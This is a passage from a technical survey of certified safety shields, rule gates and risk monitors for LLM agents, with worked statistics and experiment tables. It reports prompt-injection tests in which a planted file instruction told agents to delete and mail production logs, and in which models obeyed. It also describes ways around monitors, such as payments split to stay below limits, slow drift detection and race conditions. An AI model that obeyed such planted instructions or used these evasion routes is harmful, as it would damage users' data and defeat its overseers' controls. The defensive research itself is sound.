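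2. An unsafe state, in which an irreversible harmful call has occurred, is permanent.
3. HALT always works, and stopping is safe.
4. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever model chose it.

The operator must also list every abstract state that could follow each state and action. The list doesn't need probabilities, but the guarantee fails if the list leaves out a possible outcome.

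The first assumption is the Markov property, which restricts only the environment. The model can store its full history, provided that this memory affects the next state only through the model's actions. The second assumption removes the earlier gap between stationary bounds and path bounds, because an agent that has ever been unsafe is still unsafe when the task ends.

Stopping is not always safe, however, because an agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. The fourth assumption is reasonable for a file system if the action or the state records every detail that matters, such as the path. It is less reasonable for a person who receives the agent's emails and learns how to manipulate one particular model.

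The predicates must also be correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates policies that software can check exactly, such as a daily cap on transfers, from those that need a fallible judge, such as a ban on emailing personal details. For the second kind, the judge's errors carry over to the certificate, as they did with a judged score.

### Estimating the transition probabilities

The logs record how often each outcome followed each combination of state and action. Baheri and Wei call each combination a row, after the rows of a transition matrix. The obvious estimate of an outcome's probability in a given row is the share of visits to that row that led to the outcome.

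Earlier outcomes influence how often the agent visits a row. Suppose a tool fails half the time and an agent retries it until it works once. The share of calls that fail in a session then averages only 31 per cent, because the agent stops as soon as it succeeds. An error formula that assumes a fixed number of observations does not apply to such a log.

Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each row before anyone looks at the data, and they use exactly the first n outcomes. If the log contains fewer than n, they treat the row's probabilities as completely unknown. For the other rows, the error radius is

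β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here k is the number of outcomes on the row's list, R is the number of rows with more than one possible outcome, and 1 − δ is the desired confidence. The radius is an upper bound on the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities.

Whether a visit is among the first n is settled before its outcome occurs, so the prediction errors have an expected value of zero even though the agent decides when to visit. A standard inequality then bounds the sum of these errors for each group of outcomes. There are 2ᵏ − 2 groups, excluding the empty and full ones. The probabilities that these bounds fail, added over all groups and rows, total at most δ, so all the estimates are within their radii at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

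*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar method to fixed datasets, but puts a separate interval around each transition probability.

### A certificate with a horizon

Let Vₖ(s) be a bound on the probability of harm within k more steps from state s. With no steps left, V₀ is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For every other k,

Vₖ(s) = the largest possible average of Vₖ₋₁ at the next state,

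where the maximum covers every permitted action and every set of probabilities within the row's error radius. Vₖ is always 1 at unsafe states and 0 after HALT. A computer starts from V₀ and works up to V_T, where T is the maximum number of steps in the task. This procedure is called robust value iteration.

The computer searches over probabilities by moving, for each action, up to β/2 of the probability from the least dangerous outcomes to the most dangerous one on the list. The limit is half of β because moving an amount x lowers one probability by x and raises another by x, which adds 2x to the total difference.

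These values form a Lyapunov-style certificate. After t steps of a task, T − t steps remain, so we track V_{T−t}(sₜ). Whatever the transcript contains, the agent picks a permitted action and the true probabilities lie within the error radius, so the expected next value is at most the present value. V_{T−t}(sₜ) is therefore a supermartingale under every permitted controller, and it reaches 1 as soon as harm occurs. By Ville's inequality, the probability of harm within T steps is at most V_T(s₀). Baheri and Wei reach the same bound by induction on the number of remaining steps.

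The maximum over actions also avoids the earlier difficulty of estimating an allowance b for the worst transcript at each score.

With a known transition law, the recursion needs no error radii and gives the exact finite-session certificate described earlier. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, show that the usual martingale certificates for a finite horizon are upper bounds on this recursion. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, show how loose a simpler certificate can be. Their example is a random walk that starts within 0.25 of zero and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each step. A polynomial barrier function with a fixed allowance per step proves that the walk stays between −1 and 1 for ten steps with probability at least 0.83, while the true probability is about 0.99.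 Finite-state models can get arbitrarily close to the true probability, but they need more computation.

The guarantee involves two probabilities, which behave differently over many tasks. The bound V_T(s₀) applies to one task, so 20 tasks with a bound of 0.05 each could have a combined risk of up to 1. The confidence level applies to the estimates from the logs. If an unlucky sample made those estimates wrong, they are wrong for every task the operator runs.

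### What 4,000 observations can prove

Consider an action with two possible outcomes, one harmless and one irreversible. Suppose the logs contain 4,000 uses of it, none of them harmful, and the model has 50 uncertain rows. At 95 per cent confidence,

β = √((2/4,000) × ln(2 × 50/0.05)) ≈ 0.062.

The worst case moves half of this, about 0.031, to the harmful outcome. If the agent can repeat the action for ten steps, the bound on the chance of harm is 1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁰, or about 27 per cent, even though the logs contain no harm. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take about 145,000 observations of that one action.

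Much of this looseness arises because the formula treats rare and common outcomes alike. If an outcome has a probability of 0.0017, the chance of never seeing it in 4,000 independent trials is about one in a thousand. Allowing a one-in-a-thousand chance of error for each of 50 rows keeps the overall confidence at 95 per cent and lowers the ten-step bound to about 1.7 per cent. According to Baheri and Wei, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) is the closest earlier work and uses exact binomial intervals of this kind.

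The result in this example also depends heavily on the lists of outcomes. Baheri and Wei point out that adding outcomes to a list is always safe and only loosens the certificate. But if the operator cautiously lists an irreversible harm as a possible result of every action, every ordinary step adds at least 0.031 to the risk. The certificate is useful only if an engineer can say with confidence that most actions cannot cause harm directly.

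### Actions that never appear in the logs

When the logs contain too few uses of an action in some state, the worst case puts all the probability on the most dangerous outcome listed for that action. If that outcome is an unsafe state, the bound on the action's risk is 1. A shield with a small risk budget must then forbid either the action in that state or every route to that state. The shield can still permit an action the agent has never tried if none of the action's listed outcomes can lead to harm.

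The logs therefore need to cover normal operation but don't need to contain any accidents. This makes the method much more practical, because operators don't have to let thousands of accidents happen, such as deleted databases, to collect the data.

To build a shield, the software starts by permitting every action in every state, then forbids one action in one state at a time until V_T(s₀) is within the risk budget ε. It chooses each removal by weighing how much it would reduce the risk against how often a competent agent would use the action, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. The procedure always ends with a certified shield, since a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk. Baheri and Wei do not claim that the result is the least restrictive shield.

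The same logs can be used to design the shield and to certify it, because the confidence statement is about the estimated probabilities. If these are all within their radii of the true values, the bound holds for every shield at once.

A fixed list of permitted actions can be stricter than necessary. Suppose an action has a 3 per cent chance of harm and the risk budget is 5 per cent. If the agent might take the action ten times, the total risk is 26 per cent, so a fixed list must forbid it altogether. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the shield keep a running budget. One use of the action lowers the budget from 0.05 to about 0.021, which does not cover a second use. Their shield allows every safe policy for the uncertain model, but it needs a simulator that can be sampled at each state and action. Baheri and Wei could get a similar effect by adding a predicate that records the first use.

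### A grid with known probabilities

Baheri and Wei built both test environments themselves. The first is a seven-by-seven grid where the true probabilities are known, so the certificate can be checked exactly. The agent has 16 steps to travel between opposite corners, and each move slips with probability 0.16. The central block of nine cells is unsafe. Without a shield, the worst possible controller enters it almost every time.

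The software used 12,000 logged episodes and a risk budget of 0.10 to build a shield with a certified risk of 0.072. The true worst-case risk was 0.009. Over 40,000 episodes, an adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted move entered the block at a rate of 0.010, close to the true worst case. A competent controller and a random one each had a rate of 0.000.

The guarantee applies over the random draw of the logs, so Baheri and Wei also generated 100 independent datasets with 2,500 episodes each and another 100 with 12,000 each. The true risk was within both the certificate and the budget for every dataset. With no failures in 100 datasets, the failure rate at each size is below 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is consistent with the guaranteed maximum of 5 per cent.

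The average true worst-case risk rose from 0.002 to 0.008 as the logs grew. Larger logs shrink the error radii, so the software can permit more actions within the same budget.

The shield forbade 50.5 per cent of state-action pairs, although 25.5 per cent would have been enough if the method could have used all the logged outcomes instead of the first n in each row. Recalculating the certificate with 120,000 episodes lowered it to 0.023 for the shield built from 12,000.

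### Five shields for a file system

The second environment is a small file system. The agent's task is to get confirmation and then write a change in the production directory, within ten calls. Its tools let it read, write, delete and send files, change permissions, and halt. The agent can cause harm in two ways. It can give itself permission to write in production before it has confirmation and then write or delete there, or it can delete something elsewhere and then use the send tool.

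Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took either route. They built five shields from the same logs and tested each against an adversary. The table's figures are averages over 200 repetitions with a risk budget of 0.05.

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0.00 | 80.2% |
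| Bayesian estimate of the probabilities | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Treats the estimated probabilities as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that produced the logs | 0.00, for that agent | 1.00 | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The competent agent succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes with every shield. The third shield assigned the unseen hazards zero probability, so it certified zero risk and then let the adversary cause harm every time. The fourth certificate was correct for the scripted agent but did not apply to the agent that replaced it.

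The certified risk of 0.00 for Baheri and Wei's shield must come from the lists of outcomes. With 4,000 observations per row, a permitted action with a harmful outcome on its list would add about 0.03 to the certified risk per step. The shield seems to have removed every listed path to harm by blocking only about 4 of the 96 combinations. The result therefore depends on the lists being complete and hardly at all on the estimated probabilities, so the grid is the better test of the statistics.

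### Language models behind the shield

Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same shield without refitting it. They used three small open models from 2024, Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at temperatures 0 and 1. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, and each ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

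None of the 1,050 episodes run with the shield ended in harm. Without it, the share that did ranged from zero to 84.7 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the risk with the shield is below 2 per cent for each controller and below 0.29 per cent on average over all seven. The table covers the five controllers with individually reported results.

| Controller | Harm without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Refusals per 100 executed calls |
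|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

At temperature 0, the largest model caused harm only when attacked, and the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 cases. The shield stopped these attacks by blocking the 39 deletions specified in the hidden instruction. The attack changed the model's proposed actions but not the file system's responses, so the theorem covers it.

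A shield can also make an agent more useful, as it did with the 3B model. That model tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation. When the software rejected the change and prompted the model again, it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Ending the task at the first forbidden proposal would have prevented this recovery. The smallest model always began with the same forbidden call and never recovered.

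An operator could not have predicted these success rates from unshielded logs. Ray makes the general point that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, one may not be able to determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness from records of its behaviour without the block. The bound on harm avoids this problem because it covers every permitted proposal, but no such bound exists for success.

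The absence of harm is weaker evidence about real deployments. The researchers wrote the file system, its predicates and its lists of outcomes, so the lists were very unlikely to be wrong. The models could reply only with the name of a tool, whereas a deployed agent also writes paths, queries and programs. The theorem would still hold for more capable models if its assumptions were met, but those models might find effects of an action that the operator had not listed.

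### Testing the Markov property

The guarantee requires predicates that capture everything about the past that affects the environment's next response. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous state once the present state and action were known. For each row with enough data, they compared outcomes after different previous states. They corrected for the number of tests so that, on average, at most 5 per cent of rejections should be false.

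The test rejected none of the 160 testable rows on the grid and none of the 15 in the file system. When Baheri and Wei deleted the predicate that records confirmation, the test rejected 4 of 7 rows. Without that predicate, the same abstract state includes agents with and without confirmation, and their next states can differ.

Passing the test does not confirm the Markov property. The test can check only rows that the agent has visited often enough, which excludes the hazards. It also looks back only one state, so it may miss a change that depends on earlier history, such as a payment service that stops asking for approval after the fifth transfer. Adding the previous action to the comparison leaves too little data in each group. On the grid, no row could be tested, and in the file system without the confirmation predicate, the number of rejections fell from 4 to 2.

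*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agent traces, shows that a test can easily miss a violation of the Markov assumption. It generated 15 sets of artificial traces from a process whose next state depends on the last two. A test on the time taken to succeed did not reject the ordinary Markov model for any of the sets, but a direct comparison with a model that uses the last two states rejected it for all 15.

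An operator who adds predicates after a failed test should use fresh logs for the certificate. The proof does not cover an abstract state shaped by the same logs used for the certificate.

If the Markov property holds only approximately, the bound must be larger. Let η be the largest amount by which the past can change a row's probabilities, measured as a sum of absolute differences. Adding η to every error radius restores the guarantee. Each step can then move up to an extra η/2 of probability towards harm, so the bound rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps. For example, if the past can change the probability of one outcome from 0.010 to 0.015 and another from 0.990 to 0.985, then η = 0.01. Over ten steps, the bound rises by up to 0.05, which is the entire risk budget in the file-system experiment.

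The logs cannot show that η is this small. The largest differences measured were 0.08 in the file system and 0.14 on the grid, and randomly shuffled data produced differences of similar size or larger. Used as values of η, these figures would add 0.4 to the bound in the file system and more than 1 on the grid. Baheri and Wei therefore describe η as a tolerance that the operator declares.

A certificate of exactly zero is an exception. If no permitted sequence of listed outcomes leads to harm, the bound stays at zero however strongly the past affects the probabilities. But the lists must be complete for every possible history of the task, including histories missing from the logs.

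## Other guarantees of bounded behaviour compared

The file system shield relied mainly on correct lists of each action's possible outcomes. An operator who knows which actions are harmful can often have software refuse them, without using a certificate function. Other methods without a Lyapunov function predict violations from past behaviour or limit how often an agent acts on false information.

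### Rules checked before each action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. In one example, the event is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user before any money moves. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model examine its own plan.

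If the software blocks every action that would break a rule, the number of violations stays at zero, whichever model proposes the actions and however long the session lasts. This is forward invariance by construction. Weaker responses, such as asking the model to examine its plan or the user to approve an action, don't provide it, because the model may still go ahead and the user may approve a transfer by mistake.

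Such a gate also has to stand between the agent and every consequential action. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, state this assumption for their framework, AgentBound, which combines rules from the access system, the agent's owner and the site where the agent acts, and applies the strictest verdict. They exclude prompt injection (planted instructions) from its scope. A payment limit would still hold under injection because it doesn't depend on why the agent proposed the payment. But some of AgentBound's rules depend on the model's confidence, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. Hard rules should therefore use only facts that the agent cannot write itself.

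The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. AgentSpec prevented over 90 per cent of unsafe code executions and, in tests with household agents, every hazardous action. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the household tasks caught only 71 per cent of the hazards, and enforcing those rules perfectly would not stop the rest.

### Ten payments of £499

If a rule caps each payment at £500 and the software blocks every larger payment, the rule holds for any model and any number of turns. The rule still allows ten payments of £499, or £4,990 in total.

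Adding the running total R to the state fixes the problem. With a daily limit of £1,000, the software allows a payment of m only if R + m ≤ 1,000, and then adds m to R. A total that starts within the limit stays within it, so R − 1,000 is a barrier function. Starting from zero, the software would allow two payments of £499 but block a third.

The total must cover every route by which money can leave. If it resets to zero each session, the agent can pay out £998 per session. The check and the update must also happen as a single step. Suppose R is £600 and two requests for £400 arrive together. Either one alone would bring the total to £1,000, but if the software checks both before it updates R, both pass and the total reaches £1,400.

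A drift score might eventually reveal a change in an agent's pattern of tool calls. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) calculate how their monitoring system, RiskGate, would respond to five transfers of $4,800 to one account, each just below the $5,000 at which a second person must approve. Their drift measure compares the agent's recent mix of tool calls with a reference mix. After four transfers, it is 0.002 bits, far below the alarm threshold of 0.085. Given the numbers of earlier calls in their example, reaching that threshold would take about 24 transfers in a row, worth some $115,000.

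No drift score could stop the first payment, because the pattern has not changed yet. A separate RiskGate rule checks for at least three payments that are each below the approval limit but together exceed it. The first three transfers already meet that condition, but the rule blocks only the fifth, after $19,200 has gone. A $5,000 cap on the running total would have stopped the second transfer. A drift score is more useful for changes that nobody thought to write a rule about.

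### Rules about order and history

A limit on a running total is one example of a rule that depends on earlier actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles such rules more generally with a system called ContrAgent. The operator writes contracts in temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". Software turns each contract into a finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed set of states as it reads the agent's actions.

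For the rule "no refund before approval", the automaton starts in a "not approved" state and moves to "approved" when an approval is given. The software blocks any refund before then as a violation. Separate counters keep totals. The same method can require a fresh confirmation before the agent sends anything after reading untrusted text. The adviser that opened a client's file and then read a web page with planted instructions would have needed this rule.

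Blocking actions cannot enforce every contract. If each refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation message, no unfinished session violates the rule, because the agent may still send the message. ContrAgent can remind the agent and record a failure when the session ends, but it cannot make it send the message. Its absolute guarantee therefore covers only rules that some finite sequence of actions can break.

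Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's figure for forbidden tasks fell from 94 to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98. ContrAgent's completion rate for permitted tasks fell from 90 to 68 per cent, because a guarantee against forbidden actions doesn't help a weaker model complete permitted tasks.

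In recorded runs of 23 models, the contracts flagged about 75 per cent of the unsafe runs overall, but only 55 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in what the contracts cover.

They also replayed recorded attacks in which tool outputs, such as emails, contained planted instructions. Across 22 models, the contracts reduced the attacks' success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 per cent. A replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after being blocked. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 per cent involved no malicious tool call. Some worked through the text of the agent's reply, which a gate on tool calls doesn't check.

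A contract violation isn't always harmful, either. On another benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed no task in all four attempts without breaking a contract. Almost all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks in the three domains all four times without breaking a contract.

### Predicting a violation from past runs

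Enforcing a rule only when the agent breaks it may be too late to prevent the harm. *ProbGuard* (called Pro2Guard in an earlier version) estimates the risk in advance. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The software uses past runs to learn a Markov chain over a few yes-or-no facts.

Suppose that, with the stove on and the robot in the kitchen, it finishes cooking safely with probability 0.8 and walks out with probability 0.2. Once outside, it returns in time or stays away too long with equal probability. Let V be the probability of an eventual violation. Then

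V(kitchen) = 0.2 V(outside)
V(outside) = 0.5 V(kitchen) + 0.5,

which gives 11 per cent in the kitchen and 56 per cent outside. If the operator accepts a risk of at most 20 per cent, the monitor steps in as soon as the robot leaves the room.

This V is the exact certificate from the earlier discussion of converse theorems, but only for the learned chain. If the robot is given a new model and walks out with probability 0.4, the true risk in the kitchen is 25 per cent, while the old chain still gives 11 per cent. The monitor's interventions also make the chain inaccurate, because it describes runs in which nobody warned the robot. *ProbGuard* analyses how many runs are needed to estimate the probabilities accurately, but more data from the old agent would not correct either error.

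In the household tests, prompting the agent again when the risk was too high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept 80 per cent of the original task completions. Halting it under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but reduced task completions further. In driving simulations, a threshold that caused no false alarms gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation. These results support using the chain as an early warning, but they don't establish a limit on the remaining risk.

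### Conformal certificates for single decisions

Sometimes the agent knows the rule but is wrong about the facts. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) considers an agent that remembers a folder as disposable and an email address as approved, when both memories may be out of date. SafeCommit lists several possible versions of the facts and permits an action only if it is safe in every version that remains plausible. If no action qualifies, the agent makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or hands over to a person.

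Conformal prediction scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence and treats as plausible those that score no higher than a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the software takes n past cases in which the true world is known, ranks the true worlds' scores from lowest to highest, and picks the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information, the new true world's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it exceeds the cut-off with probability at most α.

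An unsafe commitment is possible only if the true world is missing. If the probability that the software fails to list that world is β, the chance of an unsafe commitment is at most α + β. The bound doesn't assume a transition law or a particular distribution of scores, but it does require a correct judgement of which actions are safe in each world. It also requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and an attacker can violate this assumption by planting false memories.

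In a simulation with α = 0.05, an agent that acted on the single best-fitting world made unsafe commitments in 41.2 per cent of episodes. SafeCommit reduced that rate to 2.6 per cent and completed the task in 97.4 per cent of episodes. The simulator always listed the true world, so β was zero. Akewar and Ranjan present the experiment as a proof of concept, not as evidence about deployed agents.

The 5 per cent limit, α, applies to all episodes, including those in which the agent does nothing, so the error rate among actions can be higher than α. Without the harmless checks, SafeCommit made unsafe commitments in 2.5 per cent of episodes but acted in only 47.2 per cent of them, so 5.3 per cent of its actions were unsafe.

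The bound also covers only one decision, so the risks add up over a session, as the shield's do over many tasks. Keeping the total risk for 20 decisions at 5 per cent requires α = 0.0025 and at least 399 calibration cases. The proof assumes that the true world is still in the set when the agent chooses to act. If the agent checks repeatedly within one decision, a separate guarantee for each check would not be enough, because a bound at a fixed moment doesn't cover a moment that the agent chooses.

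### Actions that carry a proof

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026), the language model proposes actions in a fixed format. Each action has a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which should be true afterwards. For a deletion, the precondition might be that the file is in a temporary folder and has a backup. The software runs an action only if Lean verifies its precondition. If each postcondition implies the next action's precondition, the proofs combine into a certificate for the whole sequence.

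In a small test file system, this method blocked 67 per cent of injected unsafe actions and no legitimate deletions. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent of the unsafe actions. The method missed the 95 per cent target Koomullil had set in advance because the preconditions did not cover some of the dangers. The log showed which preconditions to extend.

An ordinary program that tests the same preconditions would block the same actions. The proof adds a record that an outsider can verify without trusting that program, and a way to check a plan before its first step. Checking a plan in advance also depends on the postconditions, which are claims about what the tools do. If a backup tool reports success but saves nothing, Lean will accept a plan that deletes the only copy.

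### Contracts between layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* uses contracts to link its separate checks on an agent's plan, surroundings and movement, so that each layer guarantees what the next one assumes. As with Bhardwaj's chains of agents, adding up the probabilities of failure gives a bound without assuming independence. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three succeed is at least

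p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

or 94 per cent if each probability is 0.98. If we also know each layer's success rate when the earlier layers have succeeded, multiplying the three rates gives the exact probability.

The paper also gives an intermediate formula that adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together, but it is not a valid lower bound. Suppose all three layers always fail in the same 2 per cent of cases. The formula then gives 0.94 + 3 × 0.02 = 1.00, but the true probability of success is 0.98. Adding only two of the three pairs always gives a valid lower bound, which here is exactly 0.98. The error matters because layers that share one language model are especially likely to fail together.

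Replacing that model leaves the structure of the contracts intact but requires new estimates of every probability. Gradual change is harder, because an ordinary contract gives no guarantee once its assumption fails. The paper proposes robust contracts, in which violating the assumption by ε would weaken the guarantee by at most an amount proportional to ε. This requires a measure of distance between behaviours, which nobody has for the meaning of an agent's plans. The quantitative theorem that the paper describes as missing would have to cover robust contracts. The drift bounds theorem doesn't fill this gap, because it assumes a constant pull towards compliance.

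### Running risk estimates

RiskGate claims to estimate a bound on unobserved risk by adding measures of drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of groups, and suspicious sequences of actions. The agent may act if its estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds this sum by a safety margin. Marín and Chaudhary describe this as "a design principle, not a theorem". The sum does not bound the probability of harm. They have not yet tested the system empirically.

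RiskGate provably always has a permitted response, but only because switching the agent off is always permitted. The proof doesn't show that the agent stays within its limits while running. The drift alarm has a separate statistical guarantee, which limits false alarms but not missed violations.

RiskGate also combines three margins (for drift, bias and the stability of its own thresholds) into one index and forecasts when the index will reach zero. In a worked example about loan decisions, only the bias margin is shrinking. It is 0.376 and falls by about 0.0021 per decision, so it will run out after 181 decisions. The forecast from the combined index is 1,219 decisions, because the other two margins mask the decline. Marín and Chaudhary call such a forecast conservative because it is an upper bound on the remaining time, but overestimating that time is the dangerous error for a warning system.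 They rely on separate alarms for each margin to catch such cases earlier, so RiskGate is best understood as a monitor.

### The methods side by side

The table includes the main Lyapunov-type certificates for comparison.

| Method | Object certified | Claim | Horizon | Main assumptions | Under attack | If the model is replaced | Evidence on live agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and temporal contracts | Each action, given the recorded history | No listed violation | Any | The gate sees and can block every relevant action | Holds, but harms outside the rules get through | Still holds if the tools are the same | ContrAgent blocked 98% of forbidden tasks |
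| Learned Markov chain | A model of one agent's behaviour | Estimated risk of a violation | Rest of the task | Markov property, enough past runs, unchanged behaviour | Estimates may be wrong | Needs new runs | Unsafe behaviour fell by 65% to 94% in household tests |
| Conformal certificate | One decision | Unsafe with probability at most α + β | One decision | Exchangeable cases, correct safety judgements | Fails if attackers make new cases unlike the old | Needs recalibration if the cases change | None, simulation only |
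| Proof-carrying actions | An action and its stated conditions | Every executed action met its preconditions | Length of the checked sequence | Accurate state, complete conditions | Holds, but harms outside the conditions get through | Still holds if the tools are the same | 67% of injected unsafe actions blocked in a sandbox |
| Layered contracts | A plan and its execution | Lower bound on the chance of safe execution | One execution | Correct success rates for each layer | Success rates may fall | Needs new success rates | None |
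| RiskGate | Running statistics | No bound on harm | None | Representative reference data | May miss familiar actions with a harmful total | Needs new reference data | None |
| Drift bounds theorem | An equation for a drift score | Bound on a high score | One late moment | Constant linear pull, normal noise | Fails under a steady push | Needs new constants | 1,980 sessions, none of which estimates the theorem's constants |
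| Catalogue of security settings | Attacker's payoff on an attack graph | Payoff stays within a limit set by the attacks | Any | Accurate graph, listed attacks | Holds for listed attacks | Proof holds, quality of choices may change | One laboratory network, where the agents' rules made under 2% of blocks |
| Reachability shield | A finite model of the environment | Bound on the chance of irreversible harm | T steps | Markov property, complete lists of outcomes | Holds for every permitted choice | Still holds if the environment responds in the same way | No harm in 1,050 file-system episodes |
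| Learned barriers on hidden states | A simplified model of the hidden state | Local forward invariance | Any, within that model | Accurate barriers, full control of the state | Adaptive attacks succeeded in 2% to 53% of attempts | Needs new barriers | Tests on text responses, not tool use |

### Combining methods

For the financial adviser, hard rules suit irreversible actions. Software can block emails that send client records to unapproved addresses and cap the running total of payments. A reachability shield can cover tool calls that carry a small chance of irreversible harm, and a conformal certificate can cover decisions that depend on old memories.

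Bounds on irreversible harm can be added together if they cover whole sessions. Suppose the shield limits its part of the risk to 1 per cent per session, and the adviser makes 20 memory-based decisions per session with α = 0.0025 each. If the true world is always on the list, the combined risk is at most 1 + 20 × 0.25 = 6 per cent. The drift bound cannot be included in this sum because it covers only one moment.

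A drift bound is better suited to tone and quality, where one poor reply does little damage and the next can correct it. Its score should exclude the hard rules, and the operator would first have to measure the recovery rate.

If every filter can only block actions, adding another cannot break a rule of the form "never do X", but it can break a rule that requires an action. For example, if one contract requires a receipt immediately after every refund and another forbids all outgoing messages, the agent has no permitted next step after a refund. ContrAgent checks for such conflicts before the agent runs.

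Blocking an action also changes what the agent tries next. The reachability shield's bound accounts for this, but a learned Markov chain or a fitted recovery rate may not, so the operator should estimate the chain and the rate with all the other filters switched on.
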